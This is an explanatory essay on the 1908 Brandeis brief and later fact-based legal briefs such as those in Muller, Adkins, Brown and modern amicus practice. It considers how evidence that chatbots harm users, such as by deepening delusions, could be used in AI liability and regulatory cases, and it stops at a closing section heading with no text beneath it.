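# The Brandeis brief as a model for documenting harm from AI products in liability and regulatory cases

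## What was the Brandeis brief?

A brief is a written argument that a party files with a court. Most briefs argue from precedent, the earlier decisions that bind or guide a court. In January 1908 Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later sat on the U.S. Supreme Court, filed a 113-page brief defending an Oregon law that limited women's work in factories and laundries to ten hours a day. Only two pages contained legal argument. Most of the others reproduced what factory inspectors, doctors and government commissions had written about the effects of long hours. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following month, in Muller v. Oregon. According to the University of Louisville's *The Brandeis Brief*, similar filings quickly became common and were called "Brandeis briefs." The term now means any written argument to a court that rests mainly on social, medical or economic evidence rather than precedent.

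### The bakers' case

Oregon needed this kind of evidence because of a case that New York had lost three years before. The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids states to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and judges of the period read "liberty" to include the freedom to make contracts, including labor contracts. States could limit that freedom under their "police power", the authority to legislate for safety, health, morals and the general welfare. Judges therefore upheld a limit on working hours only if they accepted that it served one of those ends.

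New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 limited bakery work to ten hours a day and sixty a week. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York*, police arrested Joseph Lochner, who owned a small bakery in Utica, after his employee Aman Schmitter worked more than sixty hours in one week. A trial court fined Lochner $50. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lochner vs. New York* (1905), the justices struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Peckham wrote for the majority that such a law is invalid unless there is "some fair ground, reasonable in and of itself" for saying that longer hours pose a material danger to health.

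Peckham spent little time on whether baking met that test. He allowed that statistics might show the trade to be less healthy than some and much healthier than others. He then relied on "the common understanding", saying that people had never regarded baking as unhealthy. He warned that if a little unhealthiness were enough, legislatures could limit the hours of bank clerks who worked in rooms without sun.

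Justice Harlan, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, did consider medical writing. He quoted a Professor Hirt on night work in overheated workshops and another author on flour dust that inflames the lungs. He also wrote that a court must resolve any doubt in a law's favor, so that "the burden of proof, so to speak" lies on whoever attacks it. The two opinions gave the next state to defend such a law a fairly clear idea of what it had to do, because they showed that the justices would consider health arguments but would start from what they took to be common knowledge.

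### How Brandeis came to the case

Oregon passed its ten-hour law in 1903. In *Lessons learned from Louis D. Brandeis*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg writes that its promoters first sought an eight-hour day for all workers, failed, and settled for a law limiting women's hours as an "opening wedge". On September 4, 1905, less than five months after Lochner, an overseer at Curt Muller's Grand Laundry in Portland made Emma Gotcher work past the limit. It was Labor Day, and Gotcher belonged to the laundry workers' union. Ginsburg takes both facts as signs that the laundry owners wanted a test case.

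A local judge fined Muller $10. He lost again in Oregon's highest court and appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. His attorney, William Fenton, argued that women were citizens with the same right as anyone else to make their own contracts. Many feminists of the time agreed, according to Lipin in *Muller v. Oregon*. Muller also argued in his brief that custom, not inferior ability, limited women's work, and that the law was perhaps meant to help the men who competed with them for jobs.

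The National Consumers League, which organized middle-class shoppers to buy only goods made under decent conditions, wanted Oregon to have a good lawyer. Its leader, Florence Kelley, had Brandeis in mind, but while she was out of town the League made her an appointment with Joseph Choate, a celebrated New York lawyer. Choate turned the case down, telling her he could not see what was wrong with a longer day for "a big husky Irishwoman" who wanted one and whose employer agreed. Relieved, Kelley went to Boston with her colleague Josephine Goldmark, Brandeis's sister-in-law. Brandeis agreed on condition that he appear as Oregon's own counsel, with the right to argue the case aloud, rather than as a "friend of the court", an outsider who files a brief in somebody else's case. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, the Supreme Court upholds limits on women* notes that he took no fee.

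Brandeis told Goldmark what sort of facts he wanted, and she, her sister Pauline and a group of volunteers searched the Columbia University and New York Public libraries for them. Dinerman, in *Pauline Goldmark*, says this took two weeks, while Ginsburg says it was done "within a month". The team could work this quickly because it did no studies of its own. It copied extracts from what government offices in Europe and America had published over some seventy-five years of inspecting factories. The oldest extracts come from British medical inquiries of 1833.

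### What the 113 pages held

The League reprinted the brief with the Court's decision in *Women in Industry* (Brandeis and Goldmark). The brief opens with eight pages of other states' laws on women's working hours. Brandeis wanted the justices to see that a ruling against Oregon would invalidate nearly all of them.

The legal argument fills pages 9 and 10 and comes almost entirely from Lochner. Brandeis accepted that the right to buy and sell labor is part of liberty. Peckham had said that an hours law falls unless there is fair ground for it, but Brandeis reversed this, writing that the law stands unless the Court can find that there is no fair ground. In support, he quoted the sentence about the burden of proof on page 68 of the Lochner report, without mentioning that the page is from Harlan's dissent. He described everything that followed in the brief as "facts of common knowledge", which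 a court may accept without proof.

The next seven pages list laws limiting women's working hours in Britain, France, Switzerland, Austria, Holland, Italy and Germany, and then in the American states, twenty of which had such laws by Brandeis's count. He wrote that no country had repealed its limit and that a court had struck one down only in Illinois.

The extracts run from page 18 to page 112. Brandeis introduces each group in a few lines and then quotes the sources at length. The groups cover damage to health, safety and morals; the benefits of a shorter day; factory output; the need for one rule for all employers; and lastly laundries. The material treated as data varied a great deal.

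- **A survey.** The Massachusetts Bureau of Statistics of Labor took the personal histories of 1,032 of Boston's 20,000 working girls in 1884. It reported that long hours and constant standing were "very generally advanced" as the reasons when work had harmed a girl's health. This is what people believed about the cause of their illness, with no comparison group.
- **Accident counts.** George Newman, a British doctor, wrote in 1906 that accidents to women in laundries had risen from 131 in 1900 to 157 in 1904, and that nearly twice as many happened from 11 to 1 and from 4 to 7 as at other times of day. Brandeis and Goldmark print no figure for how many women were at work in those years or hours. To their credit they also print a factory inspector's remark that the late-afternoon peak falls when daylight gives way to artificial light, which is a rival explanation to fatigue.
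- **Hospital records.** In 1900 another British inspector went through the registers of two London-area infirmaries to compare laundry workers with other women of their class. Laundry workers suffered far more from varicose veins and leg ulcers. Since women in many trades stood all day, the inspector put the difference down to the laundries' long and irregular hours. Of everything in the brief, this comes closest to what an epidemiologist would do now.
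- **Testimony.** Dr. W. Chapman Grigg told a House of Commons committee in 1895 that long hours in shops left many women sterile. He cited one family in which four daughters who worked in shops had no children and two who did not had borne them.

The brief also includes economic evidence. The treasurer of the Atlantic Mills in Lawrence, Massachusetts, cut the working day from ten and three-quarter hours to ten in 1867, and three and a half years later the mill produced as much in the shorter day on the same machinery. Other passages hardly count as evidence, such as one from the writer Havelock Ellis on the greater amount of water in women's muscles.

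The brief's conclusion, on page 113, is a single sentence. In it, Brandeis denied that Oregon's lawmakers had "no reasonable ground" for believing that health, safety and welfare "did not require" such a limit. In *Revenge of the triple negative*, Spillenger points out that the negatives are tangled. Read literally, the sentence means the opposite of what Brandeis intended. He meant only that a reasonable legislature could have believed that long hours endangered women. He did not need to show that the extra work had harmed Emma Gotcher, and he offered no evidence that it had.

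### What the Court made of it

The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908) only five days after receiving the brief, and ruled unanimously for Oregon less than six weeks later. Justice Brewer, who had voted with the majority in Lochner, wrote the opinion. He took the unusual step of acknowledging Brandeis's contribution, "a very copious collection" of laws and opinions. A long footnote listed the statutes and described extracts from "over ninety reports".

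Brewer wrote that these sources "may not be, technically speaking, authorities", because they contained little or no discussion of the constitutional question. He treated them as signs of "a widespread belief" that women's bodies and their role as mothers justified special laws. Public opinion cannot settle what a constitution means, he wrote, but where a constitutional limit depends on a disputed fact, a widespread and long-held belief about that fact deserves consideration. He added that the Court takes "judicial cognizance of all matters of general knowledge", as Brandeis had asked it to do.

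The Court mostly used the reports to show that people believed in the harm. Brewer went further on one point, relying on the "abundant testimony of the medical fraternity" that long days of standing injure the body. But he also wrote that history showed woman to have "always been dependent upon man", a claim he did not base on the reports. He left Lochner standing, reasoning that a state could protect women in this way even where it could not protect men. Scholars have since questioned how much the brief contributed to the result and how sound its science was.

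### From a law's defense to a lawsuit

The Supreme Court heard Muller v. Oregon on appeal, so no witnesses testified there. The people Brandeis quoted were not under oath, and Muller's lawyer could not question them. Courts tolerate this for general facts about the world, which lawyers now call legislative facts, but they apply a stricter procedure to a claim that a product injured someone.

Suppose a family believes that a chatbot led their son to harm himself, and sues the company that made it for money to compensate for the injury. This is a damages suit, and the family is the plaintiff, the party that brings a civil case. Before trial, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data, a process called discovery. An AI company might have to produce conversation logs and the results of internal safety tests, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. At trial, each side presents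 evidence, which is the testimony, records and objects offered to prove what happened. Scientific research usually comes in through an expert witness, whose training qualifies them to give the court an opinion and whom the other side may cross-examine.

The family also carries the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the judge or jury. The usual standard in civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not. If the evidence balances exactly, the plaintiff loses. Brandeis, by contrast, had argued that doubt should favor the side he represented.

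Government agencies can also act through regulatory proceedings, in which they write rules for an industry or accuse a company of breaking them. What an agency must show depends on the statute that gives it its powers.

AI companies now face all of these, and some states must also defend their AI laws in court, much as Oregon defended its ten-hour day. Could a systematic record of harm from AI products help in such cases as Goldmark's library work helped Oregon? In 1908 it was enough that a legislature could reasonably believe in the danger, whereas the family in the damages suit has to prove that this chatbot injured their son.

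## Did the brief win the case, and was its science sound?

The comparison assumes that Goldmark's library work helped Oregon, and short accounts of the case usually say that it did. The University of Louisville credits the brief with helping Brandeis to win. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Muller v. Oregon (1908)* goes further, saying that the justices' opinions before the case "relied upon abstract legal reasoning", while later ones began to draw on facts, statistics and studies. Ginsburg's law professors in the late 1950s, who admired the New Deal, taught Muller as the Court's first break from striking down social laws in the name of free contract.

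In a 2011 essay the legal scholar David Bernstein disputed almost all of it.

### Did Oregon need the brief?

Bernstein denies that Brandeis's method was as new as his admirers say. Morag-Levine (2013), in *Facts, Formalism, and the Brandeis Brief*, likewise finds that cases and briefs used non-legal evidence well before 1908. Harlan's dissent in Lochner, which cited medical writers on flour dust and night work, is an example most of the justices would have remembered.

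Bernstein also thinks the brief was less daring than it looks, because Oregon's attorney general filed a conventional one on the precedents, which let Brandeis limit his legal argument to two pages. The precedents also mostly favored Oregon. Brewer's opinion, which Brandeis and Goldmark reprint with the brief, cites decisions from Massachusetts, Nebraska, Washington and Pennsylvania that upheld such laws, and only one, from Illinois, that struck one down.

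Bernstein thinks Oregon's law was in little danger and calls Lochner an anomaly. In *The Brandeis Brief, Revisited*, a letter replying to Bernstein's essay, Liebmann says this replaces one myth with another. He lists decisions after Lochner in which the Court struck down minimum wages for women, a limit on employment agencies' fees and bans on firing union members. One of them, Adair v. United States, came in January 1908, four weeks before Muller, so the Court was still willing to strike down labor laws that winter. But none of the cases concerns working hours, so they weaken Bernstein's general claim more than his view of Muller.

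Bernstein's boldest claim is that the brief probably did not change a single vote. The vote count gives this some support. All four justices who had dissented in Lochner were still on the Court, so Oregon probably needed only one more vote. It got five more, including Peckham's, who had written the Lochner opinion.

Brewer's reasoning also supports Bernstein's view. He called it "obvious" that women's bodies and maternal functions put them at a disadvantage. To sum up more than ninety reports, he chose a remark by a factory inspector in Hanover, Germany, who had listed woman's physique, her maternal functions, the rearing of children and the upkeep of the home, and concluded that the need for a shorter day "need hardly be discussed". A judge who chose that remark probably did not need data to persuade him. Ginsburg asks whether the brief impressed the justices or only "shored up their own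 preconceptions" about the sexes, and leaves the question open.

We can't know how the case would have ended without the brief, but the opinion fits Bernstein's account better than the standard one. The reports probably gave Brewer a respectable way to distinguish Lochner, and he did rely on the doctors for the point about standing for long hours at work. The brief may have mattered more outside the courtroom. Spillenger calls its immediate impact on the movement for protective labor laws "considerable", though many scholars now think its evidence was poor.

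### How good was the evidence?

Bernstein calls the brief's contents a "hodgepodge" of inspectors' reports, testimony to legislative committees, statutes and quotations from medical books. He says some of the science was nonsense even by the standards of the time. According to Spillenger, many scholars now regard the selection as highly partial and the studies as biased and amateurish.

The pages on laundries, the trade at issue in the case, largely bear this out, although the people quoted there were often more careful than Brandeis. Thomas Oliver, a British medical expert writing in 1902, repeated the general impression that laundry women wore out young, but said it would be interesting to test this "if figures were available" on their life expectancy. A factory inspector reported that speakers at a congress of hygiene had alleged that accidents rise late in the working day, "although figures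 were not adduced". The inspector who compared infirmary records blamed lung disease among laundry workers on steam, wet floors, great heat and long hours without separating their effects, so the records can't show how much disease a ten-hour limit would prevent. Brandeis also printed, as evidence of harm to morals, a complaint about the "beer-man" who went round the laundries at ten in the morning and again in the evening.

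The way the team chose its extracts is a bigger problem than any single extract. Goldmark and her helpers searched for material on the dangers of long hours and the benefits of short ones, and found plenty. Brewer could write that the reports "all agree as to the danger" because Brandeis had no reason to print one that disagreed.

How much this matters depends on what Brandeis wanted the Court to find. On page 10 he wrote that his facts "establish, we submit, conclusively" that there is "reasonable ground" for thinking longer hours dangerous. He was claiming conclusive proof only that the belief was reasonable, which is a modest claim. He asked the Court for the same finding in the brief's closing sentence, whose tangled negatives Spillenger analyzes.

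A one-sided collection of sources can support the modest claim that a law is not arbitrary. If ninety inspectors and doctors believe that long hours injure women, a legislator can reasonably agree with them, even if all ninety are wrong. But the collection is a poor basis for deciding whether they are right.

Liebmann defends the brief on similar grounds. He argues that law in a democracy should rest on experience, not on deductions from vague ideas of natural right, and that a factual brief is a "messy device" for correcting judges who know too little about the world. He does not argue that the science was good or that it changed a vote. He used a factual brief himself, on behalf of state governments, in San Antonio v. Rodriguez, a 1973 school funding case, and both the majority and the dissent cited it. He concedes that expert opinion on economics and on the roles of the sexes keeps changing.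 From this he concludes, following the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, that judges with only a thin factual record should be slow to overturn what legislatures have done.

### What Brandeis conceded

Reformers had once asked for more than that. Morag-Levine argues that for much of the nineteenth century the two sides' positions were the reverse of those in the standard story, in which conservative judges would look only at abstract rules until progressives made them look at facts.

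Morag-Levine starts in Britain, where reformers early in the nineteenth century presented labor laws as health measures to get past the objection to interfering with markets. Their opponents answered that courts must guard against laws passed under a false pretext of public health. Toward the end of the century, American progressives responded that judges should accept a legislature's word that a health reason existed, whether the law dealt with margarine or working hours. So they tried to keep evidence about a law's benefits out of court. Lochner ended that strategy because Justice Peckham would not take New York's word that its law protected health. By assembling medical evidence for the next case, she writes, progressives "implicitly capitulated" on whether courts could tell real health laws from pretexts. *Morag-Levine on the Brandeis Brief* (2011) reproduces an earlier abstract of her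 article, which adds that the story about rigid, formalist judges arose at this point to explain why such briefs had not come sooner.

The text of the brief supports her. One of the legal rules Brandeis listed was that a "mere assertion" of a link to public health does not make a law valid, and that the link must be "real or substantial". He then put the burden of proof on the law's opponents, which limited the concession. But he had still agreed that the Court could examine the link, which meant it could also find that there wasn't one.

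### Two longer briefs

The National Consumers League kept using the method. In 1913 Oregon limited men as well as women in mills and factories to ten hours of work a day, with up to three more at time and a half. A court fined a mill employer named Bunting $50 for having a man work thirteen hours without paying him the overtime rate. Brandeis had joined the Supreme Court by the time it decided the case, and he took no part. Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor, defended the law with Goldmark's help. *The case for the shorter work day* (Frankfurter & Goldmark, 1916) filled 1,021 pages in two volumes.

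Oregon won five to three, but Justice McKenna's opinion in *Bunting v. Oregon* (1917) does not discuss the evidence in those volumes. McKenna spent most of the opinion rejecting Bunting's main argument, that the law was really a wage law. On health, he wrote that the record held "no facts to support the contention" that the limit was useless, and that the legislature and Oregon's highest court had judged otherwise. He did quote average working days, from eight hours in Australia to twelve in Russia, but he took the figures from the Oregon court. Frankfurter and Goldmark won on the burden of proof, which Brandeis had argued for in two pages.

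Six years later, Frankfurter filed another Brandeis brief and lost. Congress had set up a board in 1918 to fix minimum wages for women and children in the District of Columbia. A children's hospital sued, and so did a woman who had lost a job that paid $35 a month and two meals a day. Levy (1986), in *Adkins v. Children's Hospital 261 U.S. 525 (1923)*, says the brief linked very low pay to disease, child neglect, broken homes, prostitution and death. Justice Sutherland, writing for a five-to-three majority, found the facts "interesting but only mildly persuasive". He said lawmakers could properly consider them, but they shed "no legitimate light" on whether the law was valid.

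Sutherland thought that evidence of this kind could not answer the question before him, so stronger studies would not have helped. But he was inconsistent. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, Sutherland (1923) went on to make a factual claim without any data, asserting that no one could show that well-paid women guard their morals more carefully than poorly paid ones.

The same lawyer used the same method in both cases and got opposite results. Hours and wages raised different legal issues, so the two cases are not a clean test, but they fit Bernstein's further claim that such briefs had no clear effect on outcomes in that period. The Court did not overrule Adkins until 1937. The economist Price Fishback attributes the change to turnover among the justices and to a renewed emphasis during the Depression on the health and safety of women and children. Facts about hardship may therefore have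 had some influence, though by then many people could see it for themselves.

### The argument from women's weakness

In Muller, Brewer had upheld special protection for women because they were different from men. Sutherland argued that women had since won the vote and that differences other than physical ones had come almost to the "vanishing point", so women had the same right as men to accept low wages.

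The argument that women differ from men lasted much longer elsewhere, and did more harm. Brandeis and Goldmark wrote that doctors agreed women were "fundamentally weaker than men" in endurance. Brewer expanded on this, comparing women to minors, "though not to the same extent", and writing that even with equal legal rights, something in a woman's "disposition and habits of life" would keep her from asserting them fully. Spillenger thinks the brief was perhaps a bit more nuanced than Brewer's opinion but largely anticipated its conclusions.

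Ginsburg had to deal with the results as a lawyer in the 1970s. She grouped Muller with two later decisions that treated women as less than full persons under the Constitution. In Goesaert v. Cleary (1948) the Court let Michigan keep women from bartending, and in Hoyt v. Florida (1961) it let Florida excuse them from jury duty. She accepted that the ten-hour law responded to real conditions when an unregulated week could run to 72 hours or more. But as ordinary working hours fell, limits that applied only to women often kept them out of better-paid jobs and promotions, much as Muller's brief had warned.

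Ginsburg nevertheless admired the method and copied it. Reed v. Reed (1971) concerned an Idaho law that preferred men over equally entitled women as administrators of estates. Ginsburg calls the brief in that case "self-consciously Brandeisian" because it used economic, social and historical sources to document how law and custom had held women back. The Court struck the law down, the first time it had rejected a classification by sex. In Frontiero v. Richardson (1973), similar briefing helped end a rule that denied most married female officers benefits that married men received. The technique could therefore work against traditional beliefs as well as for them, although by the 1970s those beliefs were already changing.

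### Brown and the doll studies

Opponents of racial segregation had already used social science in Brown v. Board of Education (1954). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that segregating Black children in school gives them a feeling of inferiority, and that "modern authority" amply supported this. His footnote 11 listed seven works, starting with one by the psychologist Kenneth Clark.

Clark was best known for the doll experiments he had run with Mamie Clark. They showed Black children aged three to seven brown and white dolls that were otherwise alike, and asked which one they wanted to play with and which looked bad. In the study they published in 1947, with 253 children, about two thirds chose to play with the white doll and 59 percent said the brown one looked bad. The preference for the white doll was somewhat stronger among children in mixed schools in Massachusetts than among those in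 segregated schools in Arkansas. Critics, including the sociologist Ernest van den Haag, pointed out that this was the opposite of what one would expect if segregated schools caused the preference. The Clarks had good evidence that Black children absorbed a low view of their own color, but they had not shown that the schools were the cause. Defenders replied that the dolls were only part of the evidence, and that more than thirty social scientists had signed a broader statement for the Court.

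The legal philosopher Edmond Cahn, who supported the Brown decision, objected in 1955 to resting constitutional rights on such a "flimsy" foundation, because later studies might have different results. Something similar happened in 1963, when a federal judge in Georgia accepted as fact expert testimony that integration would harm children of both races, and refused to desegregate Savannah's schools. An appeals court reversed him the next year. The Supreme Court had already extended Brown to public beaches and golf courses in short orders that cited no psychology.

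Adkins is probably the most useful of these cases for anyone planning a brief of this kind. Frankfurter had more evidence than Brandeis but lost to a majority that did not think evidence could settle the question, so planners should find out which questions a court will let facts decide before they collect evidence. They should also choose their arguments carefully, since women remained subject to the reasoning in Muller for more than sixty years.

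## Which facts can a brief supply, and which must be proved by witnesses?

Lawyers today distinguish adjudicative facts from legislative facts, using terms that Kenneth Culp Davis, the administrative law scholar whom Liebmann follows, introduced in 1942. Davis was writing about federal agencies, which were multiplying at the time. According to *Social Authority* (Monahan and Walker, 1986), he did not want agencies to copy wholesale the rules of evidence that courts had developed for jury trials. Davis defined adjudicative facts as those an agency finds when it works out what the parties to a dispute did and in what circumstances. An agency relies on legislative facts, he wrote, when it "wrestles with a question of law or policy".

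Courts need both adjudicative and legislative facts. An adjudicative fact concerns the particular case, such as whether an overseer kept Emma Gotcher at work past the limit on Labor Day 1905. A legislative fact is general, such as whether long hours injure women, and a court may use it to decide what the law is or whether a statute is valid. Despite the name, no legislature has to find it. Brandeis's extracts all addressed the general question, so this distinction finally gave lawyers, in 1942, a theory of why he had not needed witnesses.

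### What Rule 201 covers

A judge who accepts a fact without evidence takes judicial notice of it, or "judicial cognizance" in Brewer's older term. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, allows judicial notice of an adjudicative fact only if nobody could reasonably dispute it, either because people in the area generally know it or because anyone can check it in a source of unquestioned accuracy. For example, a judge could take notice that September 4, 1905 was a Monday. In a civil case, the judge then tells the jury to treat the fact as settled.

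The rule does not govern legislative facts, and neither do the other federal rules of evidence. The drafting committee explained why in a note that draws heavily on Davis. He had argued that judge-made law "would stop growing" if judges could consider only indisputable facts. His example was Hawkins v. United States (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept an old rule against one spouse testifying against the other. The Court thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. That claim is open to dispute, and the Court had no evidence for it, but Davis thought it would be intolerable to forbid the justices to consider the question.

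The committee also describes how North Carolina's highest court treated a state table of car stopping distances. In 1964 the court referred to the table in its own reasoning when it decided that a driver could not have stopped before hitting a child. A year later it criticized a trial judge for using judicial notice to put the same table before a jury as evidence. Judges have more freedom to use such material in their own reasoning than to give it to a jury.

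Courts may still ask for testimony on a general question. In 1934, the Supreme Court sent a dispute over New York's milk law back to the trial court to take evidence on how the milk trade worked.

### One claim about chatbots, used twice

A state might pass a law requiring companies to end chatbot conversations with users who seem to be losing touch with reality, relying on the claim that chatbots can deepen delusions in some users. If a company challenged the law, the state's lawyers could support that claim by putting psychiatrists' reports and surveys of users into a brief. Under the test that Brandeis argued for, evidence on the other side is in theory irrelevant, as Karst notes in *Brandeis Brief* (1986), because people can reasonably believe something that others dispute. If a court applies a stricter test, as it may when a law restricts speech, both sides have reason to file research.

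If a man sues the company, claiming that its chatbot deepened his delusions, he has to prove that chatbots can do this, which lawyers call general causation. He also has to prove what the chatbot wrote to him, that his delusions then grew worse, and that the chatbot was the cause rather than, say, an illness that was getting worse anyway. These facts about him can't come from a survey of other users. They have to come from his messages, his medical records and the people who saw him at the time.

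The general claim does not fit neatly into Davis's categories. He described adjudicative facts as facts about the parties, and what chatbots can do to people in general is not a fact about this man or this company. But he also wrote that adjudicative facts "normally go to the jury", and in a damages suit this claim usually goes to the jury. Monahan and Walker cite a critic who found the two categories "highly elastic", and a Florida court that preferred to speak of "a plain, garden-variety fact". In practice, how a party uses the claim is what matters. The man's lawyers cannot avoid calling an expert just because their claim is general.

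The same lawsuit may also raise a question of law that general facts can help to answer. A committee comment on Minnesota's evidence rules cites McCormack v. Hankscraft, a 1967 case in which the state's highest court favored wider liability for manufacturers partly because mass production created "inevitable risks of bodily harm". If the law on chatbots were unsettled, the man's lawyers could use a brief to tell an appeals court about delusions among users generally and argue for a rule that makes companies liable. He would still need witnesses to prove his own injury.

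### What a witness faces and a brief does not

The company's lawyers can cross-examine the man's expert under oath, demand the material behind the expert's opinion through discovery, and ask the judge to exclude the opinion if the methods look unreliable. The man's lawyers can do the same with the company's experts. Davis thought a fair trial depended on giving each side these means of answering unfavorable material.

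Lawyers mostly challenge a brief with other briefs, and the researchers it quotes may not know they have been quoted. If Dr. Grigg had testified in Muller about the shopworkers who had no children, Muller's lawyer could have asked him on cross-examination how many other families he had looked at.

A brief can also present evidence that was excluded at trial. Crouch, who writes on patent law, describes a brief that the Nobel laureate Gregory Winter filed in a Supreme Court case involving the drug company Amgen. Winter argued that broad patent claims on antibodies should fail because antibody design is highly unpredictable. Amgen objected that the trial court had excluded some of the evidence he relied on.

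The setting also determines who must persuade whom, and how strong the proof must be. The table shows the usual rules in the United States, though they vary by statute and state. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensation. "Clear and convincing" evidence makes a claim highly probable, which is more than a preponderance requires.

| Setting | Who decides | Who bears the burden | Standard of proof | Role for general research |
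|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a statute | Judges | Usually the challenger; often the state, if the law restricts a right such as free speech | Whether legislators could reasonably have believed in the harm; stricter tests for some rights | Can support the whole defense, in a brief or at trial |
| Damages suit | Usually a jury | The injured person | Preponderance of the evidence | Helps to show, through an expert, that the product can cause the harm; rarely enough to show that it harmed this person |
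| Punitive damages | Usually a jury, within limits that judges enforce | The injured person | In many states, clear and convincing evidence of malice, fraud or reckless disregard | Helps to show that the company knew of the danger, if it had the research at the time |
| Enforcement action | A judge, a jury or an agency's hearing officer, depending on the statute | The government | Usually a preponderance of the evidence | Helps to show that a practice was likely to mislead or injure consumers |
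| Rulemaking | The agency, with later review by judges | The agency, which has to justify its rule | No trial standard; judges usually ask whether the agency had a reasoned basis in its record | Often the main evidence; other parties can comment on it |

### How the Supreme Court uses facts from outsiders

Brandeis represented a party to the case, so Muller's lawyers at least knew whose facts they had to answer. The psychological studies in Brown had gone through the lower courts before the justices read them. Larsen takes both points from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014) and argues that practice has since changed. The Supreme Court now gets many of its general facts from amicus briefs, which outsiders file after the trial record has closed. Felix Frankfurter, who had filed Brandeis briefs himself, complained as a justice in 1949 that such outsiders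 were using the Court as "a soap box". The number of amicus briefs still rose more than 800 percent over the next half-century.

Larsen looked up every citation of an amicus brief in the Court's opinions from 2008 to 2013, including dissents and concurrences. She found 606, of which 124 supported a claim of legislative fact.

- In 76 of the 124, or 61 percent, the justice cited only the brief and not any study or article behind it.
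- A party to the case had disputed the claim in only 35, and another amicus in only 33.
- Seventy-five appeared in an opinion for the Court.
- By her own count, 97 helped to answer a question that the justice had to resolve to decide the case. The strictest of three readers put this at 75.

State supreme courts do this much less. Larsen found 56 such citations in all fifty of them together over the same years.

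She then traced some of the claims to their sources. In a case about campaign spending on judges, Chief Justice Roberts cited a brief for examples of spending that had backfired. The brief cited a law review article, which relied on an email in its author's files. To support a statement about employers' background checks, Justice Alito cited a trade association's brief, which said, without giving a source, that 88 percent of U.S. companies ran them. In a copyright case, Justice Breyer wrote that American libraries held at least 200 million books published abroad. That number came from a post on a library group's blog, written after somebody had asked for an estimate while the case was under way.

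Her most serious example comes from Gonzales v. Carhart (2007), which upheld a federal ban on one method of abortion. Justice Kennedy admitted that he had found "no reliable data" on how often women regret an abortion, but wrote that some do and that severe depression can follow. He cited an amicus brief that relied on an anti-abortion campaigner whose research the American Psychological Association and others had rejected. The brief also contained statements from 180 women, which a campaign group had collected through an online form. The statements are evidence that some women felt regret, but they cannot show how common it was or whether abortion caused depression. A collection of chatbot users' stories would have the same weakness.

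Larsen chose these cases to make her point, and she does not estimate how many of the 124 claims had weak support. A justice who cites only the brief may also have read a good study cited in it. Still, her count of disputed claims weakens the usual defense of amicus facts, which is that opponents will expose the bad ones. In most of these cases, no opponent tried. Larsen thinks that lawyers with a word limit and dozens of briefs to answer would often rather ignore a doubtful claim than draw attention to it.

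Her remedies come from the rules for expert witnesses and for agencies.

1. The Court could accept fewer factual briefs, by having each side approve only one or two, or by forbidding a brief that presents facts to argue law as well.
2. It could require amici to explain their methods, use public data and disclose who paid for a study. It could also let the parties answer doubtful facts in a short extra letter.
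3. When it agrees to hear a case, it could announce which factual questions interest it, so that better-qualified groups come forward.
4. Justices could have to answer contrary evidence that would change the result if true, as agencies must when they make rules.

The disclosure rules look the most practical, and they would have caught the email and the 88 percent figure. Leaving the choice of briefs to the parties seems less promising, because a lawyer who wants to win may pick the most helpful experts rather than the most reliable ones, as Larsen expects.

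### Research as a kind of precedent

Monahan and Walker proposed a different solution in 1986. They accepted that courts use research in two ways but thought Davis had left judges with little guidance on how to obtain general research or assess its quality. They suggested treating research that helps a court make a legal rule as "social authority", similar to a precedent, because a good study, like a precedent, supports conclusions that reach beyond the people originally involved. Lawyers would present this research in briefs instead of through witnesses, and judges could look for more, as they do with cases that neither side has mentioned.

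Monahan and Walker would also have judges weigh a study much as they weigh an earlier decision. A ruling counts for more if it comes from a higher court, is better reasoned, involves similar facts and has been followed by other courts. For a study, judges would ask whether other scientists have reviewed it critically, whether its methods are valid, whether its findings apply to the people and situation in the case, and whether other research supports it.

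Much of the early evidence about any new product would do poorly on these tests. Monahan and Walker call case studies "close to useless" for drawing valid conclusions, since researchers often pick a case because it is unusual. A few reports of people who became delusional while using a chatbot would therefore carry little weight alone. Findings also go out of date, just as a precedent about horse-drawn wagons does once people drive cars. A study of one chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to the model that replaces it.

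Monahan and Walker prefer briefs to witnesses because briefs cost less and lawyers can update them during a long appeal. They also think a nervous expert may distract a judge from sound data. But they wrote before Larsen's count, and they relied on judges to do much of the checking, which judges have sometimes done badly. In Williams v. Florida (1970), the Supreme Court cited several "experiments" as showing no difference between juries of six and of twelve, and Monahan and Walker say that none would have passed their tests. They accept that some judges will need expert help with some studies. According to *Social Science and Judicial Precedent*, courts remain reluctant to use social science in their decisions at all.

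### Research as background to one person's case

In the remaining case, that of the man with delusions, the jury has to decide what happened to him. In 1987 Walker and Monahan described another use of research, which they called a social framework. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Faculty Q&A* explains it as general background that helps a judge or jury assess the evidence in a particular case. Walker and Monahan had already pointed to a 1984 New Jersey murder case in which the court let a defendant facing the death penalty call an expert to testify about studies relevant to whether he would be violent in the future.

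An expert in the chatbot case could similarly tell the jury what researchers have found about how people with delusions respond to a machine that agrees with them. The jury could then read the man's messages with those findings in mind. Under this approach, the expert would not say that the chatbot had made the man worse, because the studies are general and did not examine him.

This limit came into dispute in Wal-Mart v. Dukes, in which women employees tried to sue the company for sex discrimination as one nationwide group. Their expert, the sociologist William Bielby, used what he called social framework analysis to conclude that Wal-Mart's culture and promotion policies left it open to bias. Monahan, Walker and Mitchell (2008), in *Contextual Evidence*, objected that this was not what a social framework meant. Walker told the New York Times that Bielby had reached a conclusion he "had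 no basis to make". The American Sociological Association, of which Bielby was a former president, filed an amicus brief defending his methods, and some law professors complained that Monahan and Walker were acting as if they owned the idea. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let the women sue as a group. One reason was that Bielby could not say whether stereotyped thinking had affected 0.5 percent of Wal-Mart's employment decisions or 95 percent.

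## Can evidence of harm save an AI law from a constitutional challenge?

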